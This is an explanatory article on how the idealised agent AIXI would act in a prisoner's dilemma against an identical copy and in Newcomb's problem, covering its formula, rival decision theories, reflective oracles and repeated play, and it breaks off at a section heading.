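# How AIXI handles copies of itself and predictors: the prisoner's dilemma, the counting of identical agents, and Newcomb's problem

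## What does AIXI compute when it chooses an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, one that acts, receives rewards and learns from them how to collect more. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and described it at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. His single equation defines what the best possible agent would do if it knew nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could produce them. One reading of the name combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi, Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of programs at the centre of the equation.

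No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It is a limit in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. The report also points out that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An agent could be optimal by this standard and still do badly in a particular game. Critics think they have found such games, including a prisoner's dilemma against an identical agent and Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has guessed the agent's choice before the agent makes it. Whether they are right depends on details of AIXI's equation, so this section starts with the equation.

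### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action from a finite list, and then its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. The agent's lifetime is a fixed number of cycles, m, and its only goal is a large total reward over that lifetime.

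The agent has no other contact with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes the most general kind of learner as one that sends inputs to a black-box computer, watches the outputs, and has to hypothesise what program it is running. AIXI is a learner of this kind, and the outputs it receives include rewards.

### Environment programs and their weights

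AIXI's hypotheses are therefore programs. They run on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. U starts with an environment program q, reads the agent's actions one at a time, and prints a percept after each. An environment program can be as short as "print reward 1 for ever", or long enough to contain the physics of a whole universe plus instructions for where the agent's actions enter that universe and where its percepts come out.

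These programs are deterministic, but they can still represent noisy environments because, as Hutter notes, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, ten flips of a fair coin correspond to 1,024 programs, one for each sequence of heads and tails, and each program needs about ten extra bits to specify its sequence.

AIXI begins with all environment programs and gives each one the weight 2^(-L), where L is its length in bits. This weighting, called the universal prior, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The weights sum to at most 1 because no admissible program is the beginning of another. Hutter credits the preference for short programs to Ockham, and keeping every hypothesis that still fits the data to Epicurus.

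If several programs print the same percepts, the probability of those percepts is the sum of all the programs' weights. In practice, the short programs dominate the sum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) approximates the prior probability of a string x as 2^(-K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

How short a program is depends on the universal machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed size, so the lengths differ by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore. That is mostly reasonable for pure prediction, since enough data outweighs the constant, but it can fail badly for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs one universal prior under which a finite-lived AIXI finds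 all actions equally good, and another, the "dogmatic" prior, that can hold AIXI to almost any computable course of action. AIXI does not explore enough to correct such a bias, so the bias can last indefinitely. Any claim about what AIXI would do therefore has to take into account which programs are short on the chosen machine.

AIXI learns by discarding, after each cycle, every program that would have responded to AIXI's actions with a different percept from the one AIXI received. The remaining programs keep their old weights relative to one another. This is Bayesian updating for deterministic hypotheses, each of which gives the observed percept a probability of either 1 or 0.

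### The formula

In cycle k, by Hutter's definition, AIXI takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\ \sum_{x_k}\ \max_{a_{k+1}}\ \sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\ \max_{a_m}\ \sum_{x_m}\ \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big]\ \sum_{q\,\in\,Q(a_{1:m},\,x_{1:m})} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a stands for an action, x for a percept, r for the reward inside that percept and ℓ(q) for the length of program q. Q is the set of programs that print the percepts from the first to the m-th when U runs them on the actions from the first to the m-th.

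The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last, the rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. The past part of the sequence is the real history, so programs that contradict it are excluded. The square bracket multiplies this sum by the total reward remaining in the sequence. The terms further left work backwards through the future cycles. Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum over actions picks the best response.

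Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. If all the maxima were on the left, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions now, whereas putting all the sums there would let it see its whole future before its first move. Hutter compares the alternation to minimax search in games, except that AIXI takes an average where a chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

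### A world with two programs

Suppose only two programs remain, and AIXI can press a left or a right button. Program p is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. Program q is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 0 for left and 3 for right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so p has 0.8 of the total weight and q has 0.2.

With one cycle to go, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. It would press right if the reward for right under q were more than 4, so a long program can determine the choice when the reward at stake is large enough.

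With two cycles to go, the alternation starts to matter. Pressing left in the first cycle reveals which program is running, because p pays 1 and q pays 0. AIXI can then choose the better action for that program in the second cycle. The value of starting with left is 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2. Starting with right also reveals the program, but its value is 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0, so AIXI again chooses left. The best fixed plan, left twice, has a value of 1.6, so the chance to react adds 0.6.

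Suppose AIXI presses left and gets 1, which rules out program q. A third program, s, is 10 bits long and gives 1 for left and 50 for right. It remains possible alongside p for as long as AIXI keeps pressing left, because the two programs differ only in what they give for right. Its share of the remaining weight is 1/129. If one cycle remains, the expected reward is 50/129, about 0.39, for right and 1 for left, so AIXI presses left and never learns what right gives. If three or more cycles remain, trying right once raises the expected total reward, so AIXI tries it. Genewein and colleagues describe exploration in AIXI this way: the agent has no separate drive to explore, and tries things when the expected information is worth the reward given up.

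### Two features of the formula

In the calculation for one remaining cycle, the shares 0.8 and 0.2 were the same in the values of left and right. This holds in general because a program's weight depends on its length and on whether it fits the past, and the action being evaluated affects neither. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the weight of an environment as a function only of the history before the current cycle. A program that gets stuck after some action prints no further percepts and adds nothing to that action's total, but its weight does not change. AIXI therefore never treats pressing left as evidence that p is true. Joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, does reason this way.

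The other feature is that a percept may depend on the current action and earlier ones, but never on a later one. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) includes this in its definition of an environment and calls it the chronological condition. In Hutter's version, it follows from the fact that the machine U has to print each percept before it reads the next action.

The condition restricts only what AIXI perceives, not the order in which a program settles facts that AIXI has not yet seen. For example, if the agent will open a sealed box in the next cycle, a program may fix the contents at the start, or it may wait for the action and then compute what was in the box "all along". Both programs satisfy the condition, because the contents become a percept only after the action. The formula does not penalize the second program for computing the contents late, except through any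 extra length this requires.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Applying the formula exactly requires knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print the required percepts. No general method can decide this, because some programs run forever without printing them, and no test can distinguish all of these from programs that are just slow. Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a machine could keep revising its guess about the right action until the guess stopped changing, though nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed instead that AIXI is not even limit-computable, but that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is.

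All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so AIXI appears in none of its own hypotheses. This matters when it meets a copy of itself. Genewein and colleagues list it as a shortcoming of the theory that AIXI cannot consider itself, or another AIXI, as part of the environment. They add that a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues admits other universal agents into the hypotheses. The original AIXI can at most consider programs that imitate another AIXI's behaviour well enough to fit the history so far. In 2012, Hutter included how AIXI will interact with another AIXI in a list of social questions, many of which he described as essentially unexplored.

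### Explicit and ambient dependence

Two pocket calculators of the same make are in different rooms, and someone types 7 × 8 into each. The number each calculator displays depends on the keys pressed. The two displays also match, though no wire connects them, because both machines carry out the same computation and so show the same result, whatever 7 × 8 equals.

Participants in the debate about AIXI call these two relations *explicit dependence* and *ambient dependence*. Reward depends explicitly on the action if the action symbol is an input to the environment program and changes its output, as the keys do. Ambient dependence is the relation between the rooms, where the world depends on the agent's decision because it contains the computation that makes the decision, or is logically tied to it in some way.

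AIXI evaluates an action only by supplying its symbol as input to U and reading U's output. A program might contain a faithful imitation of an agent that decides just as AIXI does. The formula varies only the input, so the imitation's output changes with the input only if the program happens to compute one from the other.

That gives two kinds of environment program for any situation with a copy or a predictor in it. An *action-dependent program* computes the other player's move, or the contents of the box, from the agent's current action. An *action-independent program* produces the same move or contents whatever the agent now does. Both kinds may fit the agent's experience equally well. If the copy has always done what AIXI did, the record fits a program that uses AIXI's action as the copy's move, and it also fits one that computes the copy's moves correctly without using AIXI's action.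 A LessWrong post, *AIXI and Existential Despair*, argues from the definition alone that two models that predict equally well can lead to very different actions if they disagree about what would have followed from an output that AIXI did not give. The third program, with its untouched right button, was a small example of this.

### Three theories of rational choice

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it means for an outcome to depend on a choice, and three of the resulting theories often come up in discussions of AIXI.

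Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. It holds fixed everything its act cannot affect, especially the past and the state of distant places, and compares what each act would cause. If it is unsure about those fixed facts, it averages over the possibilities, using the same probabilities for every act.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given that it performs that act. For each act, the agent supposes it has learned that it performs the act, updates all its probabilities, and calculates the expected utility from them. The update can change the probabilities of facts that the act cannot cause, because the act can be evidence about them.

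In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy rather than a single act. A policy specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. The agent ranks policies using its prior, before any observation, and counts every place where the policy is computed. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *solomonoff cartesianism* describes the agent as asking, roughly, what would follow in the universes that contain its decision algorithm if that algorithm output X on input Y. Another participant, who does not accept UDT as a full solution to the problem discussed there, writes UDT as an equation in which the agent maximises over maps from sensory sequences to actions.

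### The two decision problems

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing each other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the version that matters for AIXI, the players are identical agents with identical histories.

CDT defects because the agent cannot affect the other player's move, and defecting earns one more point whatever that move is (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). EDT cooperates because the agent's own cooperation is excellent evidence that its twin cooperates too, so it expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. UDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. Both players compute the same policy, so the agent is choosing between both cooperating and both defecting.

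In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969, a player faces two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record puts the million in the closed box if it predicts that the player will one-box, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

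CDT takes both boxes, because the $1,000,000 is either already in the closed box or not, and the open box adds $1,000 in both cases. EDT takes only the closed box if the predictor is accurate enough. If the predictor is right with probability p for either choice, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better when p exceeds 0.5005. UDT also takes one box against a good predictor, because the prediction depends on the policy.

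Translated into environment programs, with the payoff as the reward in the percept that follows the choice, the possibilities look like this:

| Environment program | Prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Action-dependent | cooperate: 2; defect: 1 | one box: $1,000,000; both: $1,000 |
| Action-independent, copy cooperates or box is full | cooperate: 2; defect: 3 | one box: $1,000,000; both: $1,001,000 |
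| Action-independent, copy defects or box is empty | cooperate: 0; defect: 1 | one box: $0; both: $1,000 |

AIXI's hypotheses include programs of all these types. Its action depends on how much weight each type still has when AIXI chooses.

### The charges of 2011

The case against AIXI on copies and predictors has a compact source, a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss rationality and AI. The comment appears to be by Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer there on decision theory. It stands in a thread with the title "Does Solomonoff always win?", which came soon after another post on the same site, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, and carries the date 23 February 2011. Most of the thread is about universes that no program can compute. The comment turns to computable ones and finds serious weaknesses even there. It traces them to AIXI's method of induction, which considers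 explicit dependence of reward on an action symbol and does not search for ambient dependence. The charges are these:

- AIXI counts the same world several times if the world contains several instances of the agent that have received the same observations so far.
- Two identical AIXI agents would defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, because AIXI reasons about what would happen otherwise in the manner of CDT.
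- In Newcomb's problem AIXI's choice depends on how many explicit dependencies present the problem as one that favours one box and how many as one that favours two, so it is unclear what AIXI will do and there is no reason to expect it to one-box reliably.
- If a coin toss leads to a great many identical AIXI agents on one side and a single one on the other, AIXI will inflate the probability of the crowded branch and neglect what its action does in the branch where it is alone.
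- In "counterfactual mugging", where a predictor asks for money after a coin lands one way and would have paid out a larger sum after the other way only to an agent disposed to hand the money over, AIXI refuses, because it updates on how the coin fell.

The commenter also wanted somebody to write up an updateless AIXI without these faults, and expected the job to be straightforward.

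## Why would two identical AIXI agents defect against each other?

The claim in the 2011 comment that identical AIXI agents would defect comes without a derivation. To derive it, suppose two AIXI agents with the same universal machine, history and tie-breaking rule play one round of the prisoner's dilemma in the last cycle of their lives. Suppose also that every environment program that still has weight is action-independent. In some of these programs the other player cooperates, and in the rest it defects.

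Let c be the share of the weight that belongs to programs in which the other player cooperates. With the usual payoffs, the two actions have these values:

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 2c + 0\,(1-c) = 2c$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = 3c + 1\,(1-c) = 2c+1$$

Defecting is worth exactly one point more than cooperating, whatever the probability c that the other player cooperates. An agent that is 90% sure of a cooperative partner values cooperation at 1.8 and defection at 2.8. If it is only 10% sure, the values are 0.2 and 1.2. In game theory terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Evidence about the other player's character cannot change the choice, because it only affects c, which cancels out when the two values are compared.

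Both agents go through the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 each. They would have got 2 each by cooperating.

### Two outcomes that cannot happen

Anyone who knows that the players are identical can rule out the two outcomes in which they choose differently. Yet the 3c in the value of defecting comes from one of those outcomes, where AIXI defects and its twin cooperates. With c = 0.9, AIXI expects 2.8 points from defecting but will get only 1, because its twin will defect too.

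"The other machine will cooperate" is a sensible hypothesis about a machine in another room, and the error doesn't lie in any single program. AIXI's calculation leaves out the fact that the other machine's move will result from that same calculation. It could account for this only if c differed between the two lines. If c were 1 when AIXI cooperates and 0 when it defects, the values would be 2 and 1, and AIXI would cooperate. But AIXI's formula gives each program the same weight in both lines, so c can't differ.

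The derivation also depends on its premise about the programs. If a program is action-dependent, meaning that it uses AIXI's action as the twin's move, AIXI gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Such programs therefore favour cooperation by one point, while action-independent programs favour defection by one point. If action-dependent programs have a share d of the weight, cooperating is better by d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1, so AIXI cooperates if d is more than one half. The charge that AIXI defects against its twin therefore depends on how the universal prior divides its weight between the two kinds of program, and repeated play could shift that division.

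We have some reason to expect d to be small at a first meeting. A program that contains the physics of a room with two robots has to specify where the action symbol enters the room, say at the motors of one robot. The other robot's movements then follow from its own circuits. For the symbol to control both robots, the program would need a second entry point and would have to override the physics there, which would make it longer. The case is weaker in a bare game without physics, where "the other player's move equals the input" may be about as short as "the other player always defects". Which is shorter depends on the universal machine.

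### No exact copy among the hypotheses

AIXI cannot represent the other player as itself, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, place AIXI at a higher level of incomputability than the environments in its hypothesis class. When two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment outside that class.

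The class does contain programs that imitate the twin. Suppose the twin has made 20 moves. A program can store them in a table of roughly 20 bits and fit the record perfectly. But for every table that continues with "cooperate", another of about the same length continues with "defect", so tables don't help predict move 21. If the twin's behaviour has been regular, shorter imitations such as "always defects" also fit, and these do predict the next move. None of these programs represents the twin as doing whatever AIXI is about to do.

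Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same gap. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. To choose an action it has to run all of them, which takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, far more than the t steps it allows each program. So an AIXItl agent is not in its own hypothesis class, and neither is its duplicate.

### Two early statements of the charge

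Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted a task that rational thought could solve but AIXItl could not. The task had to be fair and physically realizable, it had to resemble something important in the real world, and reward alone had to define success.

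Shane Legg guessed that Yudkowsky had in mind a Gödel-like problem in which the agent must judge mathematical statements that refer to their own provability. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something quite different. He expected AIXItl to beat humans at spotting such statements, since a few punishments for wrong answers would teach it better rules. Later summaries of the discussion describe his actual example as a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror image. On this account, AIXI defects because it lacks reflectivity, the ability to reason about itself as part of the world, and so does not recognise the symmetry.

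Wei Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), objected that game theorists do not generally accept the reasoning that leads to cooperation here, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had named "superrationality". Yudkowsky answered with his "Golden Law", which says that an agent should calculate the utility of an action as the output of a mathematical pattern everywhere that pattern runs, not just on one physical machine. Both players run the same pattern, so they either both cooperate or both defect. Even an agent that cares only about its own reward should therefore cooperate.

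Yudkowsky also considered players who are similar but not identical. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability p. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if p is above 0.75, so the players have to be fairly similar.

In a LessWrong discussion of the argument some years later, one critic complained that people were judging minds by a hand-picked set of games. He argued that for every game that rewards an agent for recognising its copy, there are others in which this ability is useless or harmful. Another participant defended the choice of the prisoner's dilemma because it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The critic is right that losing one game does not contradict AIXI's optimality, which is an average over environments.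 But Yudkowsky made a narrower claim, that a certain kind of reasoning would earn more reward in this game and that AIXI could not carry it out.

Rob Bensinger's mock dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) gives a fuller account of the underlying problem. In it, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, argues with "Rob B", who draws on Yudkowsky's arguments and adds some of his own. Rob argues that a person can look at other people's brains and conclude "mine is like that", but AIXI cannot. AIXI's hypotheses leave out the whole agent, so two physically identical AIXI agents could never fully understand each other, and neither could infer anything directly about its own computations from its twin's.

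A reader asked why the agents could not learn to recognise each other by observation. In the reader's proposal, each agent would have a camera, wiggle its limbs in front of a mirror, and have a smiley face that lit up whenever it got a reward. The two would then be put in a room together. The reader added that many humans believe their minds are separate from the physical world, yet still generalise from other people to themselves. The reply was that AIXI's separation from its environment is part of its structure rather than a belief it could give up. The reader then proposed adding cables through which each agent could read the other's observations and rewards, and argued that after some years the shortest programs that fit all this data would compute "me" in the same way as "those things over there".

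AIXI could probably learn that the other machine behaves like its own. A program that describes two similar machines with one shared set of rules can be shorter than a program that describes each separately, and AIXI favours short programs. But AIXI may still see no link between its own choice and the other machine's. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI, pointed out in reply to a related criticism that Hutter's environment programs receive the agent's actions as an extra input. As long as AIXI sees its limbs do what it chose, that input fully explains its behaviour, and does so more simply than any physical mechanism. A program that also computed AIXI's actions from circuits and wiring would be longer than it needed to be. AIXI could therefore know a great deal about the other machine and still treat its own next action as a free choice unconnected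 to that machine.

### Putting the copy back

The defection could come from AIXI's lack of an exact model of its copy or from the way AIXI compares its actions. Later work makes it possible to separate these two explanations by giving agents exact models of each other.

The game of matching pennies shows the obstacle to such a model. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second will show tails, but the first would have predicted that and shown tails too, and so on without end. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A device that can determine whether any ordinary program halts does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs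 that use the device.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can query the oracle about whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where M may itself call the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no, with any odds.

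This exception is enough to deal with paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. The paper's first theorem is that some oracle meets the conditions for all such questions at once, provided that each M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An appendix extends the result to programs that may run forever. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, like those that game theorists use to show that equilibria exist.

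An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It has a model of the world that contains the other player's actual program, even if that program is identical to its own. To evaluate an action, it puts that action in place of its own output and leaves the rest of the world as it is. Fallenstein and colleagues adopt this rule explicitly as an implementation of CDT. The agent then constructs a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability

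$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether the coin comes up 1 more than half the time. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. A second theorem confirms that this procedure maximises expected utility if, and only if, the oracle satisfies its conditions for that question.

Fallenstein and colleagues' construction covers the prisoner's dilemma, although they do not discuss it. Let action 1 be defection, and divide the payoffs by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the other player cooperates, the coin comes up 1 with probability (1 − 2/3 + 1)/2, which is 2/3. If the other player defects, the probability is (1/3 − 0 + 1)/2, which is also 2/3. Both probabilities are above one half, so the oracle must answer yes and cannot answer randomly. Both agents therefore defect, even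 though each has the other's exact program in its model.

The paper's main theorem generalises this to any number of players who each choose once, simultaneously, between two actions. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its conditions for the questions they ask. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so if a game has several, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both agents defect.

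The theorem assumes a rule for evaluating actions, so it does not derive causal reasoning from the agents' self-knowledge. The rule only has to ensure that when the agent supplies the action it really takes, the model returns what really happens. For identical players, a rule that substitutes the action for both players' outputs also meets this condition. Joint defection is then worth 1/3 and joint cooperation 2/3, so the coin comes up 1 with probability (1/3 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle answers no, and both agents cooperate, as the model says they will when the agent supplies cooperation.

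The two versions give the players the same oracle and the same knowledge of each other. They differ only in what else each player supposes would change with its action, and that difference turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation. The missing copy is therefore not what makes AIXI defect. The 2003 argument was right that AIXI cannot represent the symmetry, but an agent that can represent it will still defect if it evaluates its actions causally.

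### Reflective AIXI

The agents in the Nash theorem already have a model of the game, whereas AIXI has to learn one. In a 2015 follow-up paper, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI combined the two ideas. Their reflective AIXI has a larger hypothesis class than Hutter's because its environment programs can consult a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this closes the gap because reflective AIXI is at the same level of incomputability as its hypotheses, so a world that contains another reflective AIXI can be one of them.

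Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to what the other players are really doing. Ordinary AIXI's beliefs don't contain a grain of truth when it faces an exact copy of itself, but a version that uses reflective oracles can have beliefs that do.

Wyeth and Hutter also report a 2016 result by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A randomised program could therefore approximate reflective AIXI, improving its answer the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than any shown for AIXI itself, and call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But they think it is seriously limited because it still describes an agent with unbounded computing power.

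Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Its guarantees require a class of policies that includes an optimal one, and Wyeth and Hutter say they proved in another 2025 paper, written with Leike and Taylor, that reflective oracles supply such a class. But uncertainty about its own policy does not give Self-AIXI a reason to cooperate with a twin, because its prior treats agent and environment as independent, multiplying a weight for the policy by a weight for the environment. Self-AIXI therefore learns nothing new about the other player from learning what it is about to do itself. When Wyeth and Hutter extract the beliefs about the environment from a prior of this form, they recover AIXI's own mixture, up to a constant factor.

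None of this proves that reflective AIXI defects in every round. If it gives nearly all its weight to programs in which the twin's move does not depend on its own action, it defects by the dominance argument. But its hypothesis class still includes action-dependent programs, for which the threshold of one half applies as before. An agent that can model its twin exactly may also be unsure which of the two it is, but this does not change the calculation, since defecting adds one point to its own reward in either position.

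### Is defection a mistake?

Causal decision theorists can accept the whole derivation and deny that it is a criticism. On their view, nothing the agent does can affect its twin's move. Each agent does poorly because its opponent defects, and neither could have improved its score by changing only its own move.

Defection also passes a test that causal decision theorists have used for choices that carry information. Fallenstein and colleagues describe it in discussing work by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. A choice "self-ratifies" if it still looks causally best after the agent has updated on making it. An agent that learns it will defect should expect its twin to defect, and defecting then still gives it 1 instead of 0. Cooperation fails the test because an agent that learns it will cooperate should expect its twin to cooperate, and switching to defection would then raise its payoff from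 2 to 3.

Hofstadter would reply that whatever leads one twin to switch leads the other to switch too, so neither can get the payoff of 3. He and the causal decision theorists agree on the payoffs and agree that the twins will make the same move, but they disagree about whether an agent comparing its options should hold the twin's move constant or let it vary with its own.

Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors (2014) avoid part of this dispute by making the players programs that can read each other's source code before a single round and act on what they can prove about each other. Such programs can cooperate without being exact copies, while never cooperating with an opponent that defects. Even a causal decision theorist could approve of entering one in a tournament, because its code causally influences the opponent, which reads it and responds. AIXI can't use this method because it has no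 source code to read. The theorems are also about idealised provers, and according to a note added in 2021, nobody had yet proved versions for programs with limited resources.

Wyeth first claimed to rebut nearly all of a long list of criticisms of AIXI, but later called this a drastic overstatement and said that many of the criticisms are roughly correct, though insufficiently formal. On decision theory, he argues that most objections to CDT involve an adversary with access to the agent's code, and that such situations hardly ever arise in practice. This answers Newcomb's problem better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a twin makes the same choice by running the same code, without having to read it, and software is easy to copy.

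He also suggests that a causal agent does well when a predictor simulates it, because the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. This does not apply to twins either, because neither twin's move affects the other's, whereas a simulated agent can influence what the predictor does next.

In a more relevant reply, he argues that a superintelligence that reasons causally could foresee that others will exploit it and build a successor that they cannot exploit. With twins, this works only if the agent changes its program before it is copied. The change then causes both copies to cooperate, so each gets 2 instead of 1, which gives a causal agent good reason to make it. After the copying, changing one program affects only one player, so the causal argument for defecting applies again. AIXI as Hutter defined it could not rewrite itself in this way, and Wyeth agrees that the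 original model does not cover self-improvement.

More broadly, Wyeth complains that critics mix up three questions: which decision is best, which policy is best, and which agent is best to build. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, defecting is the best reply for one player in one round, with the other's move held fixed. But a designer who has to install the same program in both players should install one that cooperates.

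## Can AIXI learn from experience to cooperate with its copy?

The dominance argument applies only to a single round in which all the weight is on action-independent programs. AIXI always gives some weight to action-dependent programs too. One of these, the mirror program, predicts that the other player's move will equal AIXI's own current move. This prediction is correct in every round against an exact copy, so AIXI might eventually give the mirror program enough weight to start cooperating.

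### The threshold of one half

As before, d is the share of the weight on action-dependent programs, here the mirror program, and cooperation beats defection by 2d − 1 points in a single round. AIXI therefore cooperates exactly when d is above 1/2, whatever probability the other programs assign to the other player cooperating.

The threshold is one half because cooperation gains one point under the mirror program and loses one under the others. If mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and a lone defector got 11, with the other two payoffs unchanged, cooperation would gain nine points or lose one, and the threshold would fall to 1/10. Newcomb's problem has an even lower threshold because the possible gain is larger still relative to the loss.

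The mirror program also has an opposite, in which the other player always does what AIXI doesn't do. Under it, defecting earns three points more than cooperating, and it may be almost as short as the mirror program. In the thread under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, one commenter argues that strange action-dependent programs come in opposite pairs, which should cancel out. That may be roughly right before any play, but one round against a copy refutes the opposite program and is consistent with the mirror program.

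### Repeated play between exact copies

What happens to d over many rounds? The calculation below is a simplified illustration and not a published theorem. It assumes that:

- both agents have the same universal machine, tie-breaking rule and lifetime, and their positions are so symmetric that they always receive the same percepts;
- each percept shows the other player's move and the reward;
- the agents know the payoffs and add up rewards without discounting;
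- only the mirror program and programs that fix the other player's moves in advance have noticeable weight. Programs in which the other player retaliates come in later.

Under these assumptions, the two agents make the same move in every round. They start with the same empty history, so they choose the same first move, receive the same percept, and enter the second round with identical histories again. Because their moves always match, no round can refute the mirror program. Its weight stays the same while the total weight of the surviving programs shrinks, so d never falls. How much d rises depends on the agents' moves.

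Suppose that both agents always defect, and that the mirror program is 10 bits longer than the program "the other player always defects". The prior odds of the mirror program to the shorter one are then 1 to 1,024. Both programs predict every percept correctly, so these odds stay the same however many rounds are played. Mutual defection rules out programs that predicted some cooperation, but d still cannot rise above 1/1,025.

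When the moves are irregular, the mirror program is much shorter than one that spells them out, because it receives AIXI's actions as input and doesn't have to encode them. Another commenter in the same thread says that, for AIXI in general, the complexity penalty applies to percepts and not to actions. A third gives the example of an agent wired to a repeater station that sends its output back. If the output is complicated, a program that repeats it is much shorter than one that ignores it and spells out the same sequence.

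An action-independent program has to produce the copy's moves by itself. If the moves follow no pattern, it needs a stored bit for each round. Each round then rules out about half the weight of the stored tables, so the odds in favour of the mirror program double. These start at 1 to 1,024, so they are even after 10 rounds and 2 to 1 after 11. By then d is 2/3, and AIXI would cooperate in a final round. The odds shift more slowly when the moves are less irregular. For example, if the agents cooperate in a random tenth of the rounds, an action-independent program loses about 0.47 bits a round on average, and the mirror program takes 21 or 22 rounds to make up its ten-bit disadvantage.

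However, the moves must be irregular even given the percepts. If both agents defect whenever a lamp shows red, the program "the other player defects on red" is short and predicts those moves correctly. An action-independent program can also predict a computable approximation of AIXI by running the copy's algorithm instead of storing its moves, which limits the program's losses to the length of that algorithm. The post's author answers the repeater example in a similar way. A program that simulates the physics of a world containing the agent will produce the agent's outputs without any extra rule. No program computes exact AIXI in general, but AIXI's moves in a game this simple could still be perfectly regular.

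### When one test pays

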